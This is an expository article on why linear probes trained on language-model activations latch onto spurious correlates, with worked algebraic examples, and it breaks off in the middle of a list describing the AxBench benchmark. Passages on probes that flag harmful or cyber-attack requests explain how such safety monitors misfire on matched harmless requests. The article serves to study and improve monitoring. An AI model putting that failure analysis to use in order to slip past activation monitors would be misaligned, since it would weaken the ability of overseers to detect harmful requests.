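# Why linear probes pick up spurious correlates when the classification task is easy

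## What a linear probe is and what its accuracy measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful. Researchers train only the probe, leaving the network unchanged, and report the probe's accuracy on new examples. This accuracy is often high and easy to overinterpret, because a probe can also score well by detecting something that is merely correlated with the property.

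### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an *activation*, which has several thousand entries in a large model. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the activations encode. Researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that texts with the property lie further along the direction than texts without it. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has exceptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues,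 2026) lists several, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. It argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. The dataset matters because the labelled examples are the probe's only information about what its label means.

### How researchers train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects whether a restaurant review praises the service. Praise for the service is the *concept*, the property that the probe is meant to detect and is named after.

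1. Collect 1,000 reviews and label each one, 1 for praise of the service and 0 for a complaint about it.
2. Run every review through the frozen network, that is, with the network's own weights fixed.
3. Save the activation x at one chosen layer. A review has many tokens, so the researcher must reduce them to a single list of numbers. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, averages over the tokens; Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, who probe for the truth of short statements, take the activation at the closing punctuation mark.
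4. Fit the probe on 800 of the reviews and test it on the other 200.

The probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a bias b, and its score is a weighted sum:

s(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The probe predicts "praise" when the score s(x) is above zero. The weight vector w defines a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

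Logistic regression finds w and b by optimisation. It turns the score into a probability, p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x))), and then minimises

L(w, b) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of review i. The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term is a common addition that keeps the weights small.

The difference-of-means method needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples to get μ⁺, averages those of the negative examples to get μ⁻, and subtracts:

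θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

When this *difference-of-means direction* is used as a probe, it replaces w, and the threshold is usually set midway between the scores of the two averages, so b = −θ · (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2. Any feature whose average differs between the two sets of reviews contributes to θ, whether or not it has to do with service. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when the examples come in pairs, the subtraction cancels what the two members of a pair share and keeps their differences.

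### Why the probe is linear

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, though others had trained classifiers on word vectors a year earlier. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. The error fell because the layers rearrange the information in the pixels until a weighted sum can extract it. They cannot add information about the image, so the probe measures how far that rearrangement has gone.

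Researchers often prefer linear probes because a powerful enough classifier could recognise a lion from the raw pixels, so its success would reflect its own abilities more than the network's. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method and its critics, reports that non-linear probes are also more prone to memorising their training data. Hewitt and Liang showed this using control tasks with random labels. However, Pimentel and colleagues, whom Belinkov also discusses, argue that a researcher who wants to estimate all the information in the activations should use the most complex probe available.

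A flexible probe can hide which feature a network tracks, as an example recounted by Lee and colleagues shows. Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while those for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99%. A non-linear probe could have computed the colour from ownership and whose turn it was, so the researchers might never have noticed which of the two the network tracked.

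However, making a probe linear doesn't prevent it from using unwanted features. If the activations represent the reviewer's opinion of the food along a direction, a linear probe can use that direction as easily as the one for service.

### Four claims behind one score

Belinkov observes that papers take a good probing score as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining the words. It helps to separate four claims that a reader might take the score to support:

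1. One can predict the labels from the activations.
2. One can read the concept itself from the activations.
3. The probe's direction w is the concept's direction.
4. The network uses that direction when it produces its output.

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that the labels can be predicted from the activations, at least for examples like those in the dataset. It doesn't show that the activations represent the labeled concept, that w is the direction for that concept, or that the network uses that direction. Suppose a probe is trained to classify whether restaurant reviews praise or criticize the service, and every review in the dataset expresses the same opinion of the food as of the service. Suppose also that the network's activations encode the opinion of the food but not of the service. The probe can still reach 100% accuracy with w pointing along the food direction, and the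 network may not use even that direction to predict the next word. If a review praises the food but criticizes the service, the probe will wrongly classify it as praising the service.

The opinion of the food is a *correlate*, meaning a feature other than the concept that varies with the label in the training data. It is a spurious correlate because the link fails elsewhere, as when a restaurant with good food has rude waiters. A correlate that the probe uses in place of the concept is a *proxy*. Two properties are *confounded* when they vary together in a dataset, so that their effects cannot be separated using that data. This example is also an *easy task*, a classification task that some correlate alone can solve almost perfectly. "Easy" describes the dataset, so the concept itself may still be subtle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives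 the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common a word is.

Even when the activations carry the concept, a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a probe has isolated it. Klein shows this using *AUROC*, which many papers report instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Let T be 1 for good service and 0 for bad, and let N be 1 for good food and 0 for bad. Klein compares the score T with the score T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. Under the mixed score, every review with good service gets at least 1, and every review with bad service gets at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of exactly 1, even though the mixed score also depends on the food.

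Klein then measured the effect on real restaurant reviews, using probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B and training data in which the opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. Nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best one, whose AUROC was 0.966. Human-written edits that changed only the opinion of the food moved these probes' "service" scores by 54 to 83% of the average gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. The mixing shown in the algebra therefore also occurs in practice, and its degree varies between probes with statistically equivalent AUROCs.

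*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) considers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training examples. It proves that such a probe puts weight on a correlate that classifies those nearest examples correctly, even if the concept alone already classifies every example correctly. This is because giving the correlate some weight moves the nearest examples further from the boundary. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if training runs long enough.

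The probe's direction w can also be wrong when no other feature correlates with the label. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the directions for truth and an unrelated feature are not at right angles. The unrelated feature varies independently of whether a statement is true, so it adds noise to the truth score. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel this noise, which improves classification. The difference between the class means stays on the truth direction because the unrelated feature averages out.

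Testing whether the network uses a direction requires changing the activations along that direction and measuring the effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark trained logistic-regression and difference-of-means probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it labeled false statements about Spanish words as true or false. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Belinkov describes, instead deleted the directions that their probes had found. High probing accuracy did not reliably predict a large loss of performance after the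 deletion.

### Why a held-out test set cannot reveal a proxy

Testing on unseen examples guards against memorisation, because a probe that relies on chance patterns in its 800 training reviews will do badly on the other 200. But a random split leaves a spurious correlate's link with the label about equally strong in both parts, so a probe that relies on the correlate will do well on the test reviews too.

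If the opinion of the food matches the label in 98% of the reviews, a probe that detects only that opinion scores about 98% on both the training and the held-out reviews. The matching scores look reassuring. A probe that detected the opinion of the service perfectly would score 100%, but the difference is only about four of the 200 test reviews, which a researcher would probably attribute to noise or bad labels. If the opinion of the food matched the label in every review, both probes would score 100%.

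The test set lacks *hard negatives*, which are negative examples that share the likely correlates of the positives but lack the concept, such as a review that praises the food and complains about the service. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the same sampling problem with a single neuron rather than a probe. The neuron seemed to detect the titles of research papers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was more than 0.95 against other text. But by raw count, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which rarely appear in a random sample of ordinary text.

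### Two uses of a probe

Some researchers build probes to detect a kind of input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that flag requests for help with cyber attacks. Such a probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it takes far less compute than having a second language model read every request. For this purpose, it does not matter whether w is the concept's direction or whether the network uses it. The probe only has to predict the labels on the requests it will receive, so relying on a correlate does no harm if the correlate still predicts the labels there.

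A probe that relies on a spurious correlate will miss attacks and raise false alarms when that correlate no longer matches the label. Cyber attacks are a hard case because harmful requests closely resemble requests from people defending their systems. Kramár and colleagues therefore included hard negatives in their training and test data, and made every test set differ from the training distribution.

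In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes for five language models on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday harmless ones. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but it fell to 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and in a similar form. On these pairs, thresholds set beforehand to catch about 95% of harmful requests still caught at least 94% of them, but also blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. By Schwarz's preset criteria, three of the five probes showed the failure clearly and two gave mixed evidence. Schwarz also trained probes directly on matched pairs in three of the models, and these could tell the two kinds of request apart. The activations in those models therefore contained the difference, but the broad training data had not required a probe to use it.

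Other researchers use a probe to support a claim about what a network represents. A proxy can undermine that claim even when the probe makes no classification errors. In a town where good food and good service always went together, a probe that reads food quality would classify service correctly, but its accuracy would not show that the network represents service quality. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) argue that probes are more likely to capture spurious correlations than to represent only the intended concept. The mistake also affects later experiments. A researcher who deletes the probe's direction to see how the network behaves without the concept deletes the proxy along with the concept or instead of it. Kumar and colleagues found that such deletion can remove features the network needs for its main task, in the worst case reducing its performance to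 chance.

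## A worked example with one concept and one topic

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects whether a text describes a drug's side effect. They collect passages that describe side effects from patient leaflets and case reports as positives, and use match reports, recipes and film reviews as negatives. The concept is the side effect, but the two classes also differ in topic, because only the positives are medical texts. We can work out which probe this dataset produces, and how it behaves on other texts, using a model with two directions, one for the concept and one for the topic.

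### The model

Write the activation of a text as

x = a·c·u + b·t·v + ε

where c is +1 if the text describes a side effect and −1 if it does not, and t is +1 if the text is medical and −1 if it is not. The network encodes the concept along the direction u and the topic along v. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. The last term, ε, stands for everything else about the text. It is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

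The numbers a and b are the strengths of the concept and topic features. We assume a = 1 and b = 4, so a change of topic moves the activation four times as far as a change in the concept. How strongly a real model encodes a given feature has to be measured. The form of this example is well established. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied a version with many coordinates for each feature, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) applies a near-identical one to linear probes.

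### Training against non-medical texts

In the training data c always equals t. The noise averages out, so the average positive activation is u + 4v and the average negative is −u − 4v. The difference-of-means direction is

θ = (u + 4v) − (−u − 4v) = 2u + 8v

Halving a probe's weights changes none of its predictions, so we can use w = u + 4v. The threshold midway between the two averages is zero. A text's score is then

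w·x = (u + 4v)·(c·u + 4t·v + ε) = c + 16t + noise

The topic contributes 16 times as much to the probe's score as the concept does, although the network encodes it only four times as strongly. The activations differ four times as much along the topic direction v, so the probe also gives v four times the weight, and the two factors multiply. The average positive example scores 17 and the average negative example scores −17. Of the 34 points between them, 2 come from the concept and 32 from the topic, so the topic accounts for 16/17 of the gap, or 94%. For a concept of strength a and a topic of strength b, the topic's share is b²/(a² + b²).

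The noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 4²) = √17, about 4.12. The average positive therefore lies 17/√17 = 4.12 standard deviations above the threshold, and the average negative lies equally far below it. Because the noise is normally distributed, the probe's accuracy is 99.998%. For a probe along v alone, the distance is 4 standard deviations and the accuracy is 99.997%. For a probe along u alone, the distance is 1 standard deviation and the accuracy is 84.1%. Out of 100,000 texts, the three probes get about 2, 3 and 15,900 wrong, respectively.

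Now suppose the network did not encode side effects at all, so that a = 0. The difference of means would point along v, and the probe would still reach 99.997% accuracy. On this dataset, it would make only about one more mistake per 100,000 texts than a probe on a network that does encode side effects.

A better fitting method would not help, because u + 4v is already the best classifier for these texts. The two classes form round clouds of equal spread, so the best boundary crosses the line between their centres at its midpoint, at a right angle. Logistic regression finds the same direction if it has enough data. For test data from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiply θ by the inverse of the within-class covariance to account for features that vary inside each class. Here neither the concept nor the topic varies inside a class, so this correction changes nothing.

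### Testing on other medical texts

The probe fails when the researcher runs it on instructions for setting a broken wrist. The text is medical but mentions no side effect, so c = −1 and t = +1. Its average score is −1 + 16 = 15, which is 15/√17 = 3.64 standard deviations above the threshold.

| Text | c | t | Average score of u + 4v | Flagged by u + 4v | Flagged by u alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
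| Leaflet that lists nausea | +1 | +1 | 17 | 99.998% | 84.1% |
| Instructions for a broken wrist | −1 | +1 | 15 | 99.99% | 15.9% |
| Memoir passage on a pill that caused dry mouth | +1 | −1 | −15 | 0.01% | 84.1% |
| Match report | −1 | −1 | −17 | 0.002% | 15.9% |

The probe flags practically every medical text, and it misses practically every side effect that turns up outside medicine.

The trained probe separates side-effect texts from other medical texts poorly even when its threshold is moved. The AUROC for these two groups is the probability that a random side-effect text scores higher than a random text from the other group. The difference between the two scores has a mean of 17 − 15 = 2 and a variance of 17 + 17 = 34, so its standard deviation is 5.83. The AUROC is therefore the standard normal probability below 2/5.83 = 0.343, which is 0.63. For a probe along u, the mean difference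 is also 2, but the standard deviation is only √2, so the AUROC is 0.92. With its threshold at 16, the best value for separating these two groups, the trained probe classifies only 60% of them correctly, compared with 84.1% for u.

The trained probe does contain the concept, since its score rises by 2 points when a side effect is present, just as the score along u does. But the weight on v contributes 16 of the 17 units of noise variance in the probe's score. Within medicine the topic is constant, so this weight adds noise but no information.

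The cleanest remedy is to use only medical texts for both classes. The class averages are then u + 4v and −u + 4v, so the topic cancels and their difference is 2u. Accuracy on this data is 84.1%, which looks much worse than 99.998%, even though the probe's direction now depends only on the concept.

### Breaking the correlation in some of the examples

Researchers more often keep their broad negatives and add some difficult cases that break the correlation. Suppose a fraction q of the side-effect texts are non-medical and the same fraction of the other texts are medical. The correlation between concept and topic is then ρ = 1 − 2q.

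This time, fit the probe by least squares, which chooses w to minimise the average of (c − w·x)². The solution is w = Σ⁻¹r, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and r is their covariance with the label. Only u and v matter, since the other directions carry nothing but noise. The variance along u is 1 from the concept plus 1 from noise, the variance along v is 16 + 1, and the covariance between the two is 4ρ:

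Σ = [2, 4ρ; 4ρ, 17] and r = (1, 4ρ)

Inverting the matrix and dropping a common factor gives

w ∝ (17·1 − 4ρ·4ρ, 2·4ρ − 4ρ·1) = (17 − 16ρ², 4ρ)

Each feature moves the score by its weight times its strength, which is 1 for the concept and 4 for the topic. The contributions of concept and topic are therefore in the ratio 17 − 16ρ² to 16ρ, which is 1 to 16 when q = 0, as before. They are equal when 16ρ² + 16ρ − 17 = 0, so ρ = 0.646 and q = 17.7%. When fewer than about 18% of the examples break the correlation, the topic outweighs the concept, and a typical text in which the two disagree gets the topic's label.

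| q | Concept : topic | Other medical texts flagged | AUROC within medicine | Accuracy on held-out texts from the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 16 | 99.99% | 0.63 | 99.998% |
| 1% | 1.6 : 15.7 | 99.95% | 0.71 | 99.0% |
| 5% | 4.0 : 14.4 | 97% | 0.85 | 95.1% |
| 10% | 6.8 : 12.8 | 79% | 0.90 | 91.7% |
| 17.7% | 10.3 : 10.3 | 50% | 0.91 | 89.0% |
| 25% | 13 : 8 | 35% | 0.92 | 87.1% |
| 50% | 17 : 0 | 16% | 0.92 | 84.1% |

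With each row of the table, held-out accuracy falls and the probe gets better at detecting the concept. A researcher who chose the training set with the highest held-out accuracy would therefore pick the one that produces the worst concept detector.

The AUROC within medicine recovers much sooner than the false-positive rate. At q = 5% it is already 0.85, but the probe still flags 97% of the medical texts without side effects. AUROC depends on how texts rank against each other, and the topic adds the same amount to the score of every medical text, so it doesn't change their ranking. It does raise their scores relative to a fixed threshold. A decent AUROC on hard negatives therefore doesn't mean that the probe is usable at its original threshold.

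A few hard negatives aren't enough because least squares minimises the average squared error over all the examples. At q = 5%, the topic alone still gives the correct label for 95% of the texts, while the noisy concept feature alone does so for 84.1%. Relying on the topic increases the error on the exceptions but reduces the total error on the other texts by more. A probe that uses only the topic is more accurate than one that uses only the concept until q reaches about 16%, which is the concept feature's own error rate.

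In general, if the noise has variance σ², the ratio of the concept's contribution to the topic's is a²(b²(1 − ρ²) + σ²) to b²ρσ². Without noise (σ² = 0), the topic contributes nothing if ρ is even slightly below 1. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a version of this for features with many dimensions in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They show that if the data contain the relevant feature without noise, plain least squares on average learns no dependence on a correlated one.

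They also show that the dependence returns with a ridge penalty, λ‖w‖². In the two-feature model, this happens because the penalty adds λ to the diagonal of Σ, exactly as noise does. With λ = 1, the topic outweighs the concept until q reaches about 27%, instead of 18%. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on data from the training distribution lies in a range where the dependence is positive and grows with λ. Tuning the penalty on an ordinary validation set therefore favours some reliance on the correlate. The logistic-regression probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* use λ = 10 on activations scaled to unit variance.

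Two variations require an even larger share of exceptions. Researchers who add hard negatives usually leave the positives unchanged. If all side-effect texts remain medical, 44% of the negatives have to be medical before the concept contributes as much as the topic. The second variation uses the difference of means instead of least squares. The concept and the topic then contribute in the ratio 1 to 16ρ, so the topic dominates until q is about 47%. At q = 25%, the difference of means flags 99.9% of the other medical texts, while least squares flags 35%. This is because the difference of means uses only the class averages, which still differ on the topic, whereas least squares also gives the topic less weight for varying within each class.

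### Why a perfect concept feature is not enough

So far, the probe has put weight on the topic because doing so reduces errors, since the concept feature alone misclassifies 15.9% of texts. But Kumar and colleagues proved that a maximum-margin probe can use a correlate even when the concept alone separates the classes perfectly.

Their result, Lemma 3.1, starts from conditions that favour a clean probe:

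1. The network is frozen, and its activations split into two separate sets of coordinates, one for the concept and one for the correlate.
2. The concept coordinates alone separate the two classes perfectly with a linear boundary.
3. Take the maximum-margin probe that uses only the concept coordinates, and look at the training examples nearest to its boundary. For these examples, the correlate coordinates also separate the two classes linearly.

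The activations are also centred on zero, so the boundary passes through the origin. Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe on all coordinates gives the correlate a nonzero weight. The third assumption introduces the correlation only for the examples nearest the boundary, so the correlate may be useless or misleading for all the others.

The proof tilts the concept-only probe slightly towards the correlate. Let m be the distance of a nearest example from the original boundary, and let g be the distance by which the correlate places that example on the correct side. After a tilt by a small angle φ, the example's distance is

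m·cos φ + g·sin φ

The first term falls by about mφ²/2 and the second rises by about gφ. For a small enough angle the gain is larger, since φ² shrinks faster than φ. Examples further from the boundary may lose distance, but if the angle is small enough they stay outside the wider margin. So some tilted probe always has a wider margin than the concept-only probe, which therefore cannot be the maximum-margin probe. Kumar and colleagues also prove the converse for a concept with a single coordinate: if the correlate does not separate the nearest examples, the maximum-margin probe leaves it out.

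Four examples are enough to see the effect. Let each pair give the concept coordinate and the topic coordinate:

- positives: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- negatives: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The sign of the concept coordinate always gives the label. A probe that uses only this coordinate has a vertical boundary, and the four examples lie at distances 1, 3, 1 and 3 from it, so its margin is 1. The two nearest examples, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also differ in topic. A probe that weights both coordinates equally has a diagonal boundary. The distance of (1, 1) from this boundary is (1 + 1)/√2 = √2, and that of (3, −1) is (3 − 1)/√2 = √2. The two negative examples are also √2 away, so the margin grows from 1 to √2, about 1.41. No boundary has a larger margin, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have opposite labels and are only 2√2 apart.

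The topic in this dataset is uncorrelated with the label, since half of the positives and half of the negatives are medical. A researcher who checked the balance of topics would find nothing wrong. The probe picks up the topic because the faint side effects are in medical texts and the blatant ones are elsewhere, and a maximum-margin boundary depends only on the faint ones. Least squares also gives the diagonal, since half the sum of the two coordinates exactly equals the label (+1 or −1) in all four cases.

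The difference of means recovers the pure concept direction here. The average positive is (2, 0) and the average negative is (−2, 0), so the difference is (4, 0). Averaging removes any correlate that is balanced across the classes, however it is distributed near the boundary. But the difference of means is more vulnerable to an unbalanced correlate than the other methods considered here, so neither kind of probe is safer on every dataset.

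### Exceptions that fail to correct the probe

The lemma also suggests when a maximum-margin probe should give the correlate no weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a dataset with examples at all four corners of a rectangle, where the concept coordinate is +1 or −1 and the correlate is +B or −B. Kumar and colleagues generalise a result from this paper. All four corners are equally near the concept-only boundary, and the correlate doesn't separate the classes. The maximum-margin probe therefore gives the correlate no weight, even if the correlate agrees with the label in 99% of the examples. This holds as long as there is at least one example at each of the two corners where the correlate and the label disagree.

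This makes hard negatives look very effective, but two things limit them in practice. The first is training time. Logistic regression reaches the maximum-margin solution only in the limit, and Nagarajan and colleagues prove that on data like these the correlate's share shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the training time. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The share also starts out higher when the correlation is stronger, because the first step of gradient descent from zero weights points along the average of label times activation, which for balanced classes is the difference-of-means direction. Any weight that this step puts on the correlate then takes a very long time to shrink. In their simulation with 2,048 examples, the correlate's weight seemed to settle at a level that depended on the strength of the correlation, although in theory it was still falling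 toward zero.

The other problem is the number of dimensions. An activation has thousands of entries, and a researcher may have only a thousand examples. A linear probe can then fit almost any labelling of the training set by using accidental details of individual texts. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show how a linear classifier can use such details to fit the examples where a correlate disagrees with the label. Of the 300 coordinates in their data, one is the label itself, one is a correlate that is ten times as large and agrees with the label in 90% of cases, and the other 298 are noise. Logistic regression on 1,000 examples classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the correlate agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

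On the test data, the probe got about 90% right where the correlate agreed with the label and about 30% where it didn't. It had used the correlate for the 900 or so ordinary training examples and fitted the 100 exceptions through their noise coordinates, which don't help classify new exceptions. The maximum-margin criterion selects this solution because it needs smaller weights than one that relies mainly on the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens, with high probability, when the exceptions are fewer than a tenth of the data, the correlate is strong enough and there are enough dimensions for the number of exceptions. There can be fewer dimensions than examples, as in their experiment. For the side-effect probe, perfect accuracy on the hard negatives in the training set therefore doesn't show that it will classify new ones correctly, so the researcher has to hold some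 back for testing.

Giving the exceptions more weight does not reliably solve the problem, since a probe that has already memorised them has no errors left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues trained logistic regression on simulated data in which 90% of the examples were ordinary, weighting the exceptions so that each group counted equally. They varied how many random features the classifier could use. The best small classifier had an error of 28.5% on its worst group, while the largest ones levelled off at around 55%. When ordinary examples and exceptions were equally common, the large classifiers did better than all the small ones. Discarding ordinary examples until the groups were the same size worked much better than reweighting, even when it removed more than 95% of the data.

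Strong correlates have a further advantage, which Holstege and colleagues derive algebraically. Both the maximum-margin criterion and a ridge penalty favor small weights. Where the activations vary a lot along a direction, a small weight is enough to change the probe's score, so both favor using that direction. In the two-feature model, the variance is 17 along v and 2 along u. To remove this advantage, Holstege and colleagues use whitening, which transforms the activations so that every direction has the same variance before the probe is fitted. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst group by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, a set of images in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are correlated with contradiction.

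Whitening removes only the preference for large features. It would leave every number in the least-squares table unchanged, because least squares without a penalty has no such preference. It also cannot help when c always equals t, because the concept and the topic then never differ in the training data.

### What the model leaves out

Real datasets have more than one correlate. Side-effect leaflets differ from match reports in topic, length, layout, tone and vocabulary, and the probe adds up all of these differences. No single correlate has to be strong. Sixteen independent correlates, each only as strong as the concept, account for 16/17 of the score gap, the same share as one correlate four times as strong as the concept. Balancing the topic controls for only one of these correlates, so the probe can still use the others.

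The model also assumes that the concept and topic directions are at right angles, which may not be true in a real network. If u and v overlapped slightly, with u·v = 0.25, even the network's true concept direction would give a score of c + t plus noise, which depends on the topic as much as on the concept. A good detector would have to tilt away from v, as logistic regression does in Marks and Tegmark's example of overlapping features.

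This example assumes that both features take only two values and that the network encodes the concept the same way in every text. A real network might encode side effects more strongly in a leaflet than in a memoir, or along a different direction in each. A probe trained on matched medical texts would then detect side effects in medical texts but fail on others, even though it had not learned a spurious correlate.

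Apart from the results on memorisation, the calculations assume enough data to know the averages exactly. Suppose the researcher has 1,000 texts and the activations have 4,000 entries. The error in the difference of means then has a squared length of about 16. This is small compared with the squared length of the confounded direction 2u + 8v, which is 68, so accuracy stays at 99.99%. But the pure direction 2u has a squared length of only 4, and the error lowers its AUROC within medicine from 0.92 to about 0.74. With a realistic amount of data, the probe trained on well-matched texts can therefore look mediocre compared with the one that relies on topic.

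## Telling a concept from unrelated text and from its neighbours

Once both classes were medical, the side-effect probe could no longer use the topic, and its direction depended only on the concept. This worked because the model had just two features. Real side-effect texts differ from other medical texts in several ways, and the researcher's choice of negative examples determines which of these differences the probe can use.

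### Four sets of negatives

Suppose each text has five features: whether it is medical, mentions a drug, describes someone's physical condition, is unpleasant, and gives quantities with units. The network encodes each feature along its own direction, at right angles to the others. We ignore noise. The medical feature has a strength of 4, as the topic did before, and the others have a strength of 1.

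| Text | Medical | Drug | Condition | Unpleasant | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect: "The tablets gave her a headache" | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Match report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anatomy of the knee | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dosage: "Take 20 mg twice a day" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Intended effect: "The tablets lowered her blood pressure" | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Illness: "The flu gave her a headache" | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

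The difference-of-means direction is the side-effect row minus the row for the negatives. With the threshold midway between the two, each of these probes separates its own training texts perfectly:

| Negatives in training | Direction | Other texts that the probe wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| Match reports | (4, 1, 1, 1, 0) | anatomy, dosage, intended effects, illness |
| Anatomy | (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) | intended effects, illness |
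| Dosage | (0, 0, 1, 1, −1) | intended effects, illness |
| Intended effects | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | illness |
| Illness | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | dosage, intended effects |

**Random text.** When the unrelated text is match reports, the proxy is the medical topic, which accounts for 16 of the 19 points between the classes. Testing the probe on any medical text without a side effect exposes this. Topic can also be a proxy within a single application. *CG-Probes* (2026), which describes probes for grading patients' queries, notes that queries about liver metastases and queries about parking differ on every scale it grades, so a probe could predict the grade from the topic. *CG-Probes* therefore pairs each query with a higher-graded one on the same topic, and keeps each cluster of topics entirely within the training, validation or test set. A probe that has only learned which topics get high grades then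 can't use that to grade queries on a new topic.

When the negative examples are other medical texts, such as anatomy texts, the probe can't use the topic to separate the two classes. But anatomy texts rarely mention a patient, a drug or anything unpleasant, so the probe can add up these three features instead. "The flu gave her a headache" has a patient and an unpleasant symptom, which is enough to put it over the threshold even though no drug is involved.

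When the negative examples are a close neighbour such as dosage instructions, they also mention drugs, so that feature cancels as well. But dosage instructions are full of numbers and units, and the probe now counts these as evidence against a side effect. A trial report that lists how many patients had nausea at each dose is a good test of this. If its quantity feature is 2 instead of 1, its score falls below the threshold and the probe misses it. When the negative examples are intended effects, the probe uses negative sentiment as a proxy. This can be tested with pleasant side effects, such as the hair growth that the blood-pressure drug minoxidil can cause, and with unpleasant intended effects, such as the diarrhoea from a laxative taken before a colonoscopy.

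"She took the tablets for her headache" and "The tablets gave her a headache" form a minimal pair. They have the same five feature values, so every probe in the table gives them the same score, but only in the second did the drug cause the headache. If the researcher trains a probe on many such pairs, the five features no longer help it separate the classes. It has to use either the causal link, if the network encodes that along a direction, or the wording. If every positive contains "gave her", for example, the probe can rely on that phrase. The researcher can test for this with "The nurse gave her headache tablets", which contains the phrase but describes no side effect, and "The tablets were to blame for her headache", which describes a side effect in the wording of the negatives.

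A minimal pair also cancels any part of the concept that both sentences share. A side effect must be both caused by the drug and unintended, but the headache pairs vary only the cause. A probe for the cause alone would also flag the lowered blood pressure, which is intended. To train the probe to separate unintended effects from intended ones, the researcher needs pairs such as "She took the tablets for her hay fever and they made her sleepy" and the same sentence with "insomnia" in place of "hay fever".

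Close negatives therefore remove topic as a proxy but can introduce other proxies. A probe can separate the positives from one neighbour using a single feature on which they differ, and it will then flag any other text that shares this feature with the positives. In the clearest case, the probe trained with intended effects as negatives detects unpleasantness and so also flags illness, while the probe trained with illness as negatives detects drugs and so also flags intended effects.

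Combining several neighbours helps. With equal numbers of dosage, intended-effect and illness texts as negatives, the direction is proportional to (0, 1, 1, 2, −1). Side effects then score 4, illness 3, intended effects 2 and dosage 0, so a threshold between 3 and 4 separates side effects from all three. The midway threshold of 2.83 still flags illness, though. And "She took the tablets for her headache" scores 4, the same as a real side effect, because the probe could separate side effects from all three neighbours without detecting the cause.

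### Random negatives and other word senses in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested a dozen methods for detecting 500 concepts in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are short descriptions, such as terms related to "root" in mathematics. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive, and the benchmark uses three kinds of text:

- **Positives:** GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model, answers an instruction from the concept's genre (prose, code or maths) and works the concept into its answer.
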